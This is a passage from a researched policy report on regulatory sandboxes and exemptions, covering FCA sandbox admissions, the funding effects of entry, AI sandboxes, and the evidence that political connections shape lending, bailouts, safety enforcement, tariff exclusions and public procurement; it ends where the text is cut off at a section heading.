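A firm applies online by describing its product and how it plans to test it. According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, the sandbox team spends two to three weeks on a first check and closes applications that don't meet the criteria, without detailed feedback. A panel of senior officials considers the rest and aims to decide within 8 to 12 weeks, and applicants can't appeal a rejection.

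A firm accepted into the sandbox spends about four weeks preparing its test with a case officer. If it needs a licence, it must apply separately for a restricted authorisation, which covers only the agreed test. Testing usually lasts about six months. The firm then reports its results and can ask the FCA to lift the restrictions, which would leave it with an ordinary licence.

Admission to a sandbox brings less regulatory relief than the name suggests. For the doctoral dissertation *Regulatory sandboxes and innovation in practice*, Fahy (2022) interviewed 21 small and medium-sized financial technology firms, 15 of which had taken part in the sandbox run by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The FCA could ask less of firms during a small test, but it could not excuse them from UK or European law. Most firms said that the sandbox made testing cheaper, and the ordinary rules had rarely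 made a test illegal. Several thought the sandbox was no faster or easier than applying for a licence in the normal way.

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* lists five requirements. The product must fall within the FCA's remit, be genuinely innovative and benefit consumers, and the firm must be ready to test it and need the regulator's support. Under "need for support", the FCA marks down firms that already have a dedicated supervisor or a large compliance team, which should favour small applicants. But the "readiness" requirement should favour large ones, because the FCA also marks down firms that lack the resources for a test or have made little effort to understand the rules.

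Most refusals depend on officials' judgement. The FCA's *Theme 4* reports that 59% of the applications it declined in 2025/26 failed on need for support and 58% on innovation (an application can fail on both). These figures cover the FCA's other innovation services as well as the sandbox. The FCA's *DI-M02* gives the share that failed on need for support as 70% in 2023/24 and 44% in 2024/25. Applicants may have changed from year to year, or officials may have read the criterion more strictly in some years.

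### How many get in

At first the FCA admitted firms in groups called cohorts, with two planned each year. It has accepted applications all year round since August 2021 (McKee and Troullinou, 2022, *The Evolution of the FCA Sandbox*). The table's figures come from the FCA's (2026) response to a freedom-of-information request. That response did not include a separate count for the first three months of 2023.

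| Period | Applications | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort 1 (July 2016) | 69 | 24 | 35% |
| Cohort 2 (January 2017) | 77 | 31 | 40% |
| Cohort 3 (June 2017) | 61 | 18 | 30% |
| Cohort 4 (July 2018) | 69 | 29 | 42% |
| Cohort 5 (April 2019) | 99 | 29 | 29% |
| Cohort 6 (July 2020) | 68 | 22 | 32% |
| Cohort 7 (June 2021) | 58 | 13 | 22% |
| After cohort 7, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
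| April 2023 to March 2024 | 43 | 4 | 9% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

The FCA accepted a third of applications to the seven cohorts, but the rate has mostly been much lower since. Some of the drop may be because the FCA lists accepted firms only once they start testing, and because some recent applicants were still waiting for a decision.

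Applications nearly tripled in 2025/26, but the FCA accepted two fewer firms than the year before. It attributes the lower acceptance rate to the higher volume and to some firms using its other support services. Staff time may also limit how many firms it can take. If so, giving a place to a favoured firm would deny one to another applicant, which was not true of the tariff exclusions.

### Banks and start-ups

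The FCA's sandbox admitted large banks from the beginning. Ellis reported in *FCA reveals identities of firms in its regulatory sandbox* that the first cohort included HSBC and Lloyds, and Financial Reporter's *Barclays and Nationwide join next round of FCA's sandbox* reported that those two firms joined the third. Banks of that size have large compliance departments, but the need-for-support criterion evidently did not exclude them, at least in the early years.

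Most applicants are small firms. The FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*, whose figures combine the sandbox with an advice service called Innovation Pathways, reports that new entrants made up 94% of applicants in payments and open banking. In wholesale finance, most accepted firms were start-ups with fewer than ten employees.

These figures can't show whether banks succeed more often than start-ups, because they don't give acceptance rates by size. Established firms made up 6% of payments applicants, or about 28 of 471. If the FCA had accepted 20 of the 28, their acceptance rate would have been 71%, compared with 43% for the whole sector, but they would still have made up only a tenth of the firms accepted. So almost all successful applicants could be start-ups even if the process strongly favoured banks.

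Small firms have complained about the cost of applying. Some rejected firms told Fahy that they could not yet explain the regulatory questions their product raised and could not afford a lawyer to do so. Other firms thought this a fair reason for refusal, since the FCA expects participants to work out for themselves how the rules apply. Finextra's *Want to join the FCA sandbox?* reported similar difficulties from a survey of participants by Deloitte and the trade body Innovate Finance, under a headline advising firms to hire a legal and compliance team first.

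This complaint is plausible, but it comes from the firms themselves. Only six of the firms that Fahy interviewed had not taken part in a sandbox, and rejected founders may blame their lack of a lawyer rather than their product. If the complaint is right, money helps sandbox applicants much as it helped applicants in the tariff process.

### Brazil's first cycle

Brazil's central bank was more selective. For the first cycle of its sandbox, which began in December 2021, it judged projects on their maturity, innovation and risk, and on the applicant's technical capacity and governance. It received 52 proposals and admitted seven. It had planned for up to ten projects and could have raised the limit to 15, so a shortage of places does not explain the refusals. It rejected some projects because they would have required a change in the law, which the bank could not make.

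Three of the seven places went to large companies. One was Itaucard, the credit-card business of Itaú, one of the country's four largest financial institutions. The other two were JP Morgan and Mercado Pago, the payments arm of Latin America's biggest online marketplace. The remaining four companies, Himov, OTC, Inco and Iupi, were much less well known.

The design may have favoured well-funded incumbents, as critics have concluded, but that depends on how many large companies applied. If large companies submitted three of the 52 proposals, all three succeeded, compared with 8% of the rest. If they submitted 22, their success rate was about the same as everyone else's. The bank's criteria would also tend to favour large companies even if officials applied them impartially, because established companies can more easily show that they have the technical capacity and governance to run a test.

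### What admission is worth

Firms value a place in the sandbox partly because it gives them credibility. Some told Fahy that banks and investors began to take them seriously as soon as the FCA accepted them, before they had tested anything. FCA staff also introduced participants to possible partners. One firm brought a hesitant insurer to a meeting with the FCA, and the insurer then agreed to go ahead.

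*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) found that firms raised 15% more capital after entering the FCA's sandbox. Their probability of raising any capital rose by 50% in relative terms, for example from 20% to 30%. Participants were also more likely to survive and to file patents. Because firms entered at different times, the study could compare those already in the sandbox with those that had not yet joined.

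A summary of their working paper, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), adds that smaller and younger firms gained most. Firms gained less if their chief executive had a background in financial law, presumably because they needed the FCA's guidance less. If Fahy's interviewees were right about the application process, the firms that would benefit most from the sandbox are among those that find it hardest to get in.

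In *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) reached a different conclusion. They matched each participant from the first five cohorts with a fast-growing start-up that had begun in the same year and industry but never entered the sandbox. The fundraising sample had 38 firms on each side, and the company-size sample had 46. They compared participants with outsiders to see whether the sandbox contained stronger firms, and compared participants before and after entry to see whether taking part had made them stronger.

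Participants had 22 employees on average, compared with 11 for outsiders, but their total assets were no larger. After adjustment for industry and date, participants were 4.6 percentage points more likely to raise capital in any given quarter. But most of this advantage existed before they entered the sandbox. They raised capital in 19.6% of quarters before entry and 16.2% afterwards, compared with 12.8% for outsiders. Neither the fall after entry nor a rise in their number of employees was statistically significant.

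The small sample probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Hellmann and colleagues' results imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −8 to +6 percentage points for the change after entry. A 50% increase from 19.6% would be nearly ten points, which is outside that range. If the two teams measured fundraising in much the same way, they therefore seem to disagree about the size of the benefit. Hellmann and colleagues suggest that the difference is partly due to the statistical models, because Cornelli and colleagues allowed the effect of a firm's characteristics to change after entry. Cornelli and colleagues also left out firms more than seven years old.

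If Hellmann and colleagues are right, the sandbox mostly attracted and admitted firms that were already doing well. They call this "screening", but their data can't show how much of it came from stronger firms being more likely to apply and how much from the FCA being more likely to accept them. Neither need involve favouritism, since a regulator that wants firms ready for a live test will tend to pick those with staff and money. Comparing the firms the FCA accepted with applicants it narrowly rejected would separate its choices from the firms' decisions to apply.

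Both teams could also be partly right. The FCA may have admitted stronger firms in general, and its approval may still have helped the youngest of them. The 15% and 50% figures are probably the upper end of what a typical firm could expect.

### Do sandboxes create privilege?

Knight and Mitchell argue in *The Sandbox Paradox* that a sandbox has to offer firms something valuable or they won't join, but whatever it offers them puts their rivals at a disadvantage. A participant can start winning customers while a competitor is still waiting for a full licence. The participant also gets private guidance from the regulator, while the competitor would have to buy advice from a law firm and be less certain that it was right. Investors may take admission as an endorsement, and enforcement staff may come to think of participants as the good firms.

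They also argue that a place is worth more when fewer firms have one, so participants have a reason to keep others out and officials can ask for more in return for granting one. This is less convincing for a scheme like the FCA's, where a participant usually leaves after about six months and has little time to benefit from keeping others out. Established banks have a more lasting interest in limiting competition, and Fahy found some sign of the banks' influence in the FCA's expectations. Several firms complained that they had to give customers paper documents, a practice that suited older companies and that the FCA seemed unwilling to challenge.

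Knight and Mitchell would keep sandboxes, but their most far-reaching remedy is to stop officials from choosing which firms enter, as Australia originally did. A firm there could begin once it had notified the regulator and shown that it met published conditions, such as having insurance and limiting its number of customers. This was close to a class exemption. In September 2020 Australia added tests of innovation and public benefit and let officials block a firm within 30 days, which restored some of their discretion.

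They also recommend a broad definition of innovation, written reasons for refusals, a right of appeal, and tests no longer than necessary. Regulators should publish what they learn so that outsiders can use it. Trade associations could apply on behalf of their members, as a US consumer-finance regulator allowed, but this might move the advantage to firms that belong to an association.

How a sandbox treats competitors may matter most. Utah's financial sandbox favours applicants who have a rival already taking part, whereas the FCA marks applicants down if there are many similar products. The second or third firm with an idea may therefore find it harder to get into the FCA's sandbox than the first. The FCA also falls short on giving reasons and allowing appeals, though it could easily give better feedback. According to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox*, it has promised this to unsuccessful applicants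 to a climate-themed cohort that closed to applications on 30 November 2026.

Defenders of sandboxes can reply that they mainly help newcomers. Start-ups gain more than banks from a cheaper way to test a product without a full licence, because banks already have one. The larger funding gains for small and young firms support this. Hellmann and colleagues also found benefits for firms outside the sandbox. After a firm entered, more start-ups appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and more of them raised money after a year. These results are suggestive at best, because the effects were clear at only some of the time lags tested and the FCA may have admitted firms from industries that were about to grow anyway. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that participants shut out their rivals.

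None of these studies tests whether political connections help a firm get in. Knight and Mitchell said there were too few data to tell whether the privileges they feared existed. The two funding studies can't show whether connections help, because a connected firm might find it easier both to enter the sandbox and to raise money. A proper test would need the names of the firms that the FCA refused, but the FCA, unlike USTR, keeps proposals confidential.

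### AI sandboxes in late 2026

The FCA now runs a separate scheme for AI called the Supercharged Sandbox. It received 132 applications for the first round and supported 23 firms. For the second round, which runs from July to December 2026, it received 199 applications (Duncan, 2026, *FCA reveals details of second Supercharged Sandbox group with support from Anthropic*) and selected 21 organisations (FCA, *Supercharged Sandbox*). The acceptance rate fell from 17% to 11%. The second group includes Scottish Widows, a large pensions and insurance company, and the payments firm TrueLayer.

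Participants mainly get computing power, synthetic data and AI software, so the scheme is closer to a subsidy than to an exemption. The AI company Anthropic supplies them with its Claude models under an agreement with the FCA, according to Financial Planning Today's *FCA signs deal with Anthropic to boost Sandbox AI support*. As a supplier, Anthropic did not need to win a place in the scheme, but the agreement gives it a working relationship with the regulator.

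The European Union's AI Act requires member states to provide AI sandboxes. Small and medium-sized firms based in the EU, including start-ups, have priority if they meet the entry conditions, and they generally take part for free. Participants that follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith do not face fines under the Act. Priority should help small firms when places are short, but they still have to prepare an application that qualifies.

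The EU is also trying to make sandboxes in all fields more alike. The European Commission proposed a non-binding recommendation on 9 September 2026. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, interprets it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that member states have since agreed common principles, and that the recommendation calls on them to keep paperwork low for both authorities and firms. Simpler forms would probably help the firms that Fahy interviewed more than priority access would.

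In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let AI companies apply through the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for renewable two-year waivers of federal rules. Unlike the FCA, which makes its decisions independently of ministers, that office answers to the president, so a company with friends in the administration would have an obvious place to lobby for a waiver.

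## What harm does favouritism in exemptions do?

An importer has a fair complaint if it pays a 25% tariff while a politically connected rival pays nothing. But the public may lose little if the rival's request for an exemption was about as good as the importer's. Favouritism does wider harm if officials exempt firms that will misuse the freedom, if the prospect of exemptions changes the rule itself, or if firms waste money competing for favours. The evidence is strongest for the first of these, but most of it comes from safety inspections, bank loans and bailouts, which only partly resemble exemptions.

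### Do favoured firms turn out worse?

Officials who ask less of connected applicants will approve some they would otherwise have refused, and those firms should do worse later. Researchers can therefore look for favouritism in later outcomes, such as loan defaults, without judging the original applications. This method can mislead if connected firms are riskier on average, because they would then do worse even if officials held everyone to the same standard.

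Khwaja and Mian (2005), in *Do Lenders Favor Politically Connected Firms?*, examined loans to more than 90,000 companies in Pakistan between 1996 and 2002, nearly all the country's corporate lending. They counted a company as connected if one of its directors had stood for election. Connected companies borrowed 45% more than similar companies, and their default rate was 6.2 percentage points higher. The whole difference in defaults came from government-owned banks, where politicians could influence staff promotions and transfers. At private banks, connected companies defaulted slightly less often than others.

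Among companies that borrowed from both kinds of bank, the extra default rate at government banks shrank to 1.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. A company that stops paying one lender usually defaults on all of them, so this small gap doesn't rule out bad lending by the government banks. It suggests that they had taken on worse borrowers, many of which had no private loans at all. They also lent more to connected companies that had poor repayment records. When a company's politician won office, its borrowing from government banks rose by about a fifth relative to its borrowing from private ones.

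Khwaja and Mian found that government banks meant to run on commercial lines favoured connected companies, while those with an explicit social purpose, such as agricultural development, showed no such preference. They separated the two groups because a government bank might have good reasons to make risky loans, for instance to create jobs in a poor district.

"Do Lenders Favor Politically Connected Firms?" estimates that preferential lending to connected companies costs Pakistan between 0.3% and 1.9% of GDP a year, but calls the figures speculative. The upper figure attributes all defaults at government banks above the private banks' rate to corruption, even when the borrower had no politician on its board. It also assumes that the defaulted money was badly invested. Counting only the connected companies' excess defaults would lower the upper figure to just under 1%.

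The cost can be far smaller outside Pakistan. A World Bank blog post on political lending in Mexico puts the loss from extra defaults at 0.004% of GDP. The comparable part of the Pakistani estimate is 0.16% to 0.3% of GDP, at least forty times as large.

Duchin and Sosyura (2012), in *The politics of government investment*, studied the US bank rescue of 2008 and 2009, in which the Treasury invested about $205 billion in banks in return for dividend-paying shares. They excluded the largest banks, which the government might have saved anyway, and traced 424 applications, of which officials approved 337. A bank's chance of approval was 9.1 percentage points higher if one of its directors had worked for the Treasury or a banking regulator, and 6.3 points higher if its head office was in the district of a House member on a key finance subcommittee. Donations to losing challengers and lobbying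 of unrelated agencies made no clear difference, which makes it less likely that connected banks succeeded simply because they were better run.

The researchers then compared the quarter of recipients with the strongest connections to the quarter with the weakest. The two groups had performed similarly before the rescue, but afterwards the quarterly return on assets fell by 0.2 points more in the connected group, and quarterly share returns fell by 1.4 points more. If connections had mainly helped officials to identify sound banks, the connected recipients should have done better. Their poor returns are evidence against the idea that connections improved the government's choices, though they don't prove that a rescue was a mistake, because the government also wanted to keep the financial system stable.

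OneUnited Bank of Boston received about $12 million in bailout money in December 2008, despite a regulator's order over its lending practices and executive pay. Representative Barney Frank of Massachusetts, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, acknowledged that he had put a provision into the bailout law to help the bank. According to Duchin and Sosyura, the bank missed all its dividend payments to the Treasury in 2009 and 2010.

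The American banks had similar records before the rescue, so it is unclear whether officials chose weaker banks or connected banks became careless once they had the money. Faccio, Masulis and McConnell provide better evidence that governments apply lower standards to connected companies in *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts*. They studied 450 connected companies in 35 countries and found that governments were more likely to bail them out than similar companies without connections. Among the rescued companies, the connected ones were already performing worse at the time of the bailout, and they continued to perform worse afterwards.

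### Deaths at connected companies

When a company escapes a safety rule, people can die. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) studied listed Chinese companies in mining, chemicals, metals and construction from 2008 to 2013. It counted a company as connected if one of its top executives had been mayor or vice-mayor of its home city, or a provincial or national official of at least that rank. Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at the others. After adjustment for industry, province, sales, state ownership and other factors, the gap was about 0.05, which still left the death rate at connected companies roughly three times as high.

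The gap was about the same when Fisman and Wang compared each company with itself, in years with and without a connected executive. A lasting feature of the company, such as an unusually dangerous mine, can't explain that. But a company might hire a former official just as it moves into riskier work. Fisman and Wang tested several other explanations, including that connected companies report deaths differently, and found little support for them.

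They also looked at enforcement, using press reports of major safety violations. In years without a death, connected companies had no such reports, compared with a rate of 4.6% for similar companies without connections. The numbers are small, so this difference could be due to chance. In years with a death, the rates were almost identical, at about 16%. The protection therefore seems to have ended once somebody died. Investors apparently thought so too, since shares in connected companies fell by more than 8% relative to others in the thirty trading days after a fatal accident.

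Some provinces made officials' promotion depend on meeting safety targets. Death rates then fell, mainly at connected companies, which suggests that officials could have enforced the rules on these companies all along. But the provinces chose whether and when to adopt the policy, so something else may have changed at the same time. Connected companies also began to receive fewer fines for pollution. Fisman and Wang suspect that these companies began using their influence to escape environmental rules instead of safety rules, although the companies may simply have polluted less.

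### How far does this apply to exemptions?

A company that inspectors leave alone has something close to an unofficial exemption, so the Chinese study is more relevant than the others to safety and pollution rules. The main difference is that a formal exemption can be public and carry conditions. Workers who know their employer has one can at least ask what replaces the missing safeguard. When officials quietly ignore a breach, they don't have to require a replacement safeguard.

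Loans and bailouts differ from exemptions because they provide money, which the lender or taxpayer can lose if the recipient fails. A tariff exclusion also reduces government revenue, but a badly run importer does no more damage by importing a product tariff-free than a well-run one would. Favouritism in exclusions does harm mostly by keeping relief from firms that needed it more. Even this harm may have been limited in the programme for Chinese goods, where an exclusion covered everyone who imported the product.

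The quality of the recipient matters most when the rule protects other people from what the firm does, but direct evidence is missing for these cases. No published study appears to have compared what connected and unconnected recipients of formal exemptions did afterwards. The plants eligible for the 2025 air-pollution exemptions were dirtier than others, but that doesn't show whether the connected plants among them behaved worse.

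### How exemptions change the rule

A government that can grant exemptions may choose a different rule from one that cannot. Barron and Rakoff saw this as an advantage because it lets legislators pass more demanding schemes. Two economic models of the tariffs on Chinese goods estimate how large such effects might be. In both models, officials use exclusions to pursue the government's aims rather than to reward friends, so the results concern discretion and lobbying more than favouritism.

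In Chor, Grant and Li's model, as Xie describes it, the government uses a tariff to shift income from American importers to American producers and to push down the prices that Chinese suppliers receive. After the 2016 election, the government cares less about Chinese producers' profits, so it wants a higher tariff. But it has to set a single rate for all the goods under a customs code, and it doesn't know which of them American buyers can get only from China. A tariff on those goods hurts importers and does little for American producers, which gives the government a reason to keep the rate down when it can't grant exclusions. If it can grant them, it can find out which goods these are, exempt them, and set a higher tariff on the rest.

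Exemptions can leave the public worse off even when they lower the average tariff. Suppose a tariff code covers two goods, imported in equal amounts, and the government would like a 25% tariff on one and a 5% tariff on the other. If it must choose one rate, it picks 15%. If it can exempt the second good, it charges 25% on the first and nothing on the second, which is closer to what it wanted. The average tariff falls from 15% to 12.5%. But the economic harm from a tariff grows roughly with the square of the rate, so the single rate causes 15² + 15² = 450 units of harm, while the higher rate with an exemption causes 25² + 0² = 625.

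In Chor, Grant and Li's model, the government sets an average tariff of 21.5% when it can grant exclusions and 20.7% when it can't. Compared with ordinary tariffs, the country loses $14.4 billion with exclusions, 21% more than the $11.9 billion it loses without them. An extra 0.8 points can matter this much because each further point does more harm than the last, and the tariff is already far above 9.9%. That is the rate the model gives for a government that wanted only to improve the prices at which the country trades.

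The result depends on the government's aims differing from the public's. A government that cared only about general welfare would use exclusions to reduce the harm. The result also requires officials to think about future exclusions when they set the tariff. They may not have, since the actual rates were round numbers such as 25% and USTR created the exclusion process after importers had objected. And a higher rate is harmful here only because the tariff was already too high. If a pollution limit is too weak, being able to excuse the one plant that can't comply might lead a regulator to set a stricter limit for the others.

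Yan keeps the exclusions and examines what lobbying adds, using the signalling model in which only firms with enough at stake pay to lobby. Here the model starts at an earlier stage, when the government sets a tariff for each industry. Lobbying then gives officials an imprecise estimate of how much an exclusion would serve the government's aims. They approve the request if the expected benefit plus a random political factor is at least zero.

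Yan fitted the model to data on tariffs, lobbying and approvals. The fitted model implies that lobbying was highly informative but that its cost kept many firms from lobbying. In the model, allowing firms to lobby lowers the average tariff from 24.3% to 20.7% and raises the share of requests that officials approve from 4.8% to 7.9%. It also reduces the welfare loss by about 18%, from $2.59 billion to $2.12 billion.

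Nearly all of this gain comes from the lower tariff. Yan separated the two effects by supposing that the government set the tariff expecting one situation and then found itself in the other:

| Tariff | Loss if firms cannot lobby | Loss if firms can lobby |
|---|---|---|
| 24.3%, set by a government that expects no lobbying | $2.59 billion | $2.60 billion |
| 20.7%, set by a government that expects lobbying | $2.17 billion | $2.12 billion |

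Once the tariff is fixed, lobbying hardly changes the loss. The better-informed exclusions save about $50 million at the lower tariff, but at the higher tariff they save less than the lobbying costs.

The model's main benefit therefore depends on why the government would set a lower tariff. Yan argues that a higher tariff would make more firms pay to lobby, and that the government takes this cost into account. That reason seems too weak, because total lobbying costs in the model are only about $37 million, while the lower tariff brings in about $700 million less revenue. Yan's formula for the government's aims also has no term for lobbying costs.

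Other assumptions in the model favour lobbying. The model treats the government's political priorities as fixed, so a firm can inform officials but can't buy a favour from them. For some parameter values the model allows several outcomes, and Yan selects the one in which most firms lobby and officials learn the most. The model also gives firms that don't lobby an approval rate of 3.1%, when the actual average across industries was 9.4%, which makes lobbying look more necessary than it was.

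The two models don't directly contradict each other. Chor, Grant and Li compare a tariff with exclusions to one without, while Yan compares exclusions with and without lobbying. Exclusions could raise the tariff, and lobbying could then partly reverse the increase. But the models are in some tension, because a government better able to tell products apart sets a higher tariff in Chor, Grant and Li's model and a lower one in Yan's. Chor, Grant and Li's reasoning is easier to believe, since it doesn't rely on the government worrying about lobbying costs.

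Neither model's dollar figures deserve much weight. One model puts the loss under the actual system, with both exclusions and lobbying, at $14.4 billion and the other puts it at $2.1 billion, even though the average tariffs are almost the same.

Favouritism would probably make matters worse in both models. If officials gave exclusions to their friends, the exclusions would no longer go to the products on which the tariff did the most damage. A government that rewards supporters with exclusions also has a reason to keep the tariff high, because relief from a 25% tariff is worth more than relief from a 10% one. And exempt firms have much less reason to campaign against a bad rule, as Schuck suspected of the small oil refiners in the 1970s. These effects are plausible, but nobody has measured them for the tariffs.

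### What firms spend to win

Competing for exemptions uses up the time of lawyers, lobbyists and managers who could be doing more useful work. The standard model of this waste is the *Tullock contest*, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Each firm decides how much to spend competing for a single prize, and the losers don't get their money back. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, so a firm that spends $2,000 out of $10,000 has a 20% chance.

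Suppose two firms compete for an exemption worth $1 million and each spends $250,000. Each has an even chance, so its expected gain is $500,000 − $250,000 = $250,000. If one firm raised its spending to $350,000, its chance would rise to 58%, but its expected gain would fall to about $233,000. If it cut its spending to $150,000, its expected gain would be $225,000. Neither firm has a reason to change its spending, and together they spend half the value of the exemption.

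More generally, a firm that spends x while its rivals spend R in total has an expected gain of V × x/(x + R) − x, where V is the value of the prize. It should keep spending until another dollar adds only a dollar of expected winnings, which happens when V × R/(x + R)² = 1. If there are n identical firms, R is (n − 1)x. Each firm therefore spends V(n − 1)/n², and together they spend V(n − 1)/n. For a prize of $1 million, this gives:

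| Number of firms | Spending by each | Total spending | Expected gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| 5 | $160,000 | $800,000 | $40,000 |
| 10 | $90,000 | $900,000 | $10,000 |

As more firms compete for an exemption, the total they spend trying to win it approaches its full value. This spending uses up most of the gain from the exemption, whichever firm wins.

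Actual political spending is far below this. In Yan's model, lobbying for tariff exclusions cost about $37 million in total, similar to the amounts firms disclosed. The exclusions saved importers about $12.6 billion a year, so lobbying cost roughly 0.3% of one year's savings.

One reason for the gap is that USTR could approve as many requests as it liked, so one firm's success didn't require another's failure. Rivals could also use the same exclusion, so each importer would rather let another pay the lobbyist, which tends to hold spending down.

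Spending may also have had much less effect than the contest model implies. The $12.6 billion in savings, divided among USTR's 6,817 approvals, comes to about $1.8 million a year for each approved request. If lobbying raised the chance of approval by five points, as Yan estimates, it was worth about $92,000 per request. Firms that lobbied filed 4,839 requests, for a total benefit of around $450 million, or twelve times the cost. If lobbying added only 0.3 points, the bottom of Yan's margin of error, the benefit would have been about $27 million, less than the firms spent. So either lobbying was well worth the money and most firms overlooked it, or its true effect may have been small.

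The contest also assumes the rivals are equals. Suppose instead that officials count each dollar from a connected firm as three. With one connected firm, one unconnected firm and a prize of $1 million, each firm now spends $187,500, and the connected firm wins three times out of four. Total spending falls from $500,000 to $375,000, because the unconnected firm has less reason to try and the connected firm can win with less. If officials count each of the connected firm's dollars as nine, the total falls to $180,000. Strong favouritism can therefore occur alongside low spending, so a regulator that attracts few lobbyists isn't necessarily fair.

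Some of the cost doesn't appear in lobbying records. Firms may pay for influence by hiring former officials, as the Chinese companies did, or through a politician who already owns part of the firm, as in Pakistan. Firms also spend money on applications. USTR refused 45,929 requests, and if each cost $5,000 to prepare, firms spent about $230 million on failed applications, six times Yan's figure for lobbying. Firms would have spent much of that money even if officials had been perfectly impartial.

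The money spent on political donations may be the smallest part of the harm. Only about 5% of the banks that Duchin and Sosyura studied had funds that gave to members of the key House subcommittees, and those gave an average of $16,444, while the average government investment in a bank was $263 million. If donations that small did influence officials, the cost to the public came from investing in weaker banks, and a cap on donations alone might have done little to prevent it.

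## Does limiting officials' discretion reduce favouritism?

If officials use their discretion to help connected firms, limiting it should reduce favouritism. The best tests of this come from public procurement, in which governments buy buildings, goods and services from private firms. Many countries require an open auction for large contracts but let officials choose which firms to invite for small ones. When a government changes the contract value above which an auction is required, researchers can compare the winners before and after the change. Exemption programmes rarely allow such a comparison, so there is much less evidence on how to prevent favouritism in them.

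### Two reforms that gave buyers more choice

In July 2011 Italy raised the contract value below which public bodies could easily negotiate with invited firms, from €500,000 to €1 million. Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio and colleagues (2021), in *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement*, used this change to study public works bought by Italian municipalities. They counted a firm as connected if a director or shareholder was, or had been, a local politician. They used *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change among contracts the reform affected with the change among smaller contracts it did not affect. For example, if the share of winners that were connected rose by five percentage points in the affected group and one point in the other, the estimated effect would be four points.

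In an earlier working paper, Baltrunaite and colleagues examined 9,079 contracts worth between €200,000 and €800,000. The reform increased the use of negotiation by 16 percentage points and the share of connected winners by 3.6 points, compared with an average of about 8%. It also led to the selection of winners whose labour productivity in the year before the contract was about 9% lower. The two groups of contracts had followed similar trends before the reform, which makes it more likely that the reform caused these changes.

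The number of bidders fell by 13, against an average of 42, but the mix of firms bidding hardly changed. Connected firms became more common among winners but not among losing bidders, so officials seem to have favoured them mainly when choosing the winner, rather than when deciding whom to invite. Most of the increase went to firms connected to politicians on the same political side as the local government, as one would expect if officials were helping their allies.

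The size of the effect is less certain. The reform changed the procedure for only about one contract in six. If it worked entirely through those contracts, the chance that a connected firm won one of them rose by about 22 percentage points, which is very large compared with an average of 8%. Officials may have negotiated mainly when they already had a firm in mind, which would explain the large increase, but the true effect could also be smaller than the estimate.

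Hungary made a similar change in the same year. It let agencies choose which firms to invite for purchases below 25 million forints, about $90,000, as long as they invited at least three. *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2017) covers about 51,000 contracts for purchases other than construction. After the reform, agencies used the new procedure for more than half of them. The estimated values of many contracts also began to cluster just below the limit. Agencies set these estimates themselves, so some agencies were evidently lowering them to avoid an auction.

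Comparing contracts on either side of the limit is misleading, because contracts from the agencies keenest to avoid auctions end up just below it. Winners there were about 32% less productive than winners just above. After Szucs modelled which agencies chose to avoid auctions, the estimated productivity loss from discretion itself fell to between 10% and 12%, and the estimated price increase was 6% to 8%. The model also suggests that agencies would give up more of a contract's value to gain discretion when a connected firm was bidding. The published version, Szucs (2024), *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, also reports that discretion benefited firms with ties to the party in central government. The price increase is the firmer result, because the published model estimates it more precisely than the effect on productivity.

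### Why another Italian study found benefits

In *The effect of discretion on procurement performance*, Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo (2016) reached a more favourable conclusion. They used regression discontinuity to compare Italian public works valued just below and just above an earlier limit of €300,000. This method assumes that projects on the two sides are otherwise alike, so they left out road works, whose values clustered suspiciously near the limit.

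Discretion made the same firm more likely to win contracts repeatedly from the same buyer. That could be a sign of favouritism, but prices, cost overruns and delays did not clearly get worse, and the projects closest to the limit finished sooner. The researchers report on VoxEU that repeat winners delivered faster and that firms with better records were more likely to win again. Discretion lets a buyer reward a builder for good work, which is hard in an auction that goes to the lowest bidder.

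The two Italian studies conflict less than they seem to. Coviello and colleagues did not examine political ties, and Baltrunaite and colleagues had no data on the quality of the finished works. A councillor's firm could win more often and still finish on time. Baltrunaite and colleagues say the two teams' results are broadly comparable where they measured the same things, such as cost overruns. They also found that municipalities reported less about how projects turned out when they had more discretion, so studies of completed projects may miss some of the worst ones.

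The effect of discretion probably depends on the quality of the buyer too. Baltrunaite and colleagues ranked municipalities by corruption risk, the education of their politicians and officials, and how much they reported about past projects. Discretion helped connected and less productive firms mostly in municipalities in the lower half of the ranking. Hoekman and Taş (2023), in *Discretion and Public Procurement Outcomes*, likewise found that the effects of discretion depend on how effective the government is.

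Competition may also limit favouritism when officials have discretion. Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues (2020), in *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement*, matched more than 200,000 Italian contracts to a confidential list of people the authorities suspected of corruption. Firms with a suspect among their owners or top employees were no more likely to win negotiated contracts than open auctions, except when officials had invited fewer bidders than the law required. Their probability of winning was then 1.9 percentage points higher.

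Officials negotiated about 60% of contracts in 2012, up from 10% in 2006, and they invited enough bidders to comply with the rule for 83% of negotiated contracts. If the extra negotiations broke the rule at the same rate as the rest, the change would have shifted only about 0.16% of all contracts to suspect firms (0.50 × 0.17 × 1.9 points). Decarolis and colleagues estimate an even smaller shift, and they associate greater discretion with 14% fewer delays. But a firm can have political ties without being suspected of a crime, and an official who prefers a former councillor's company may be breaking no law. Favouritism could therefore have grown while corruption, as the police define it, stayed much the same.

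### How exemptions differ from contracts

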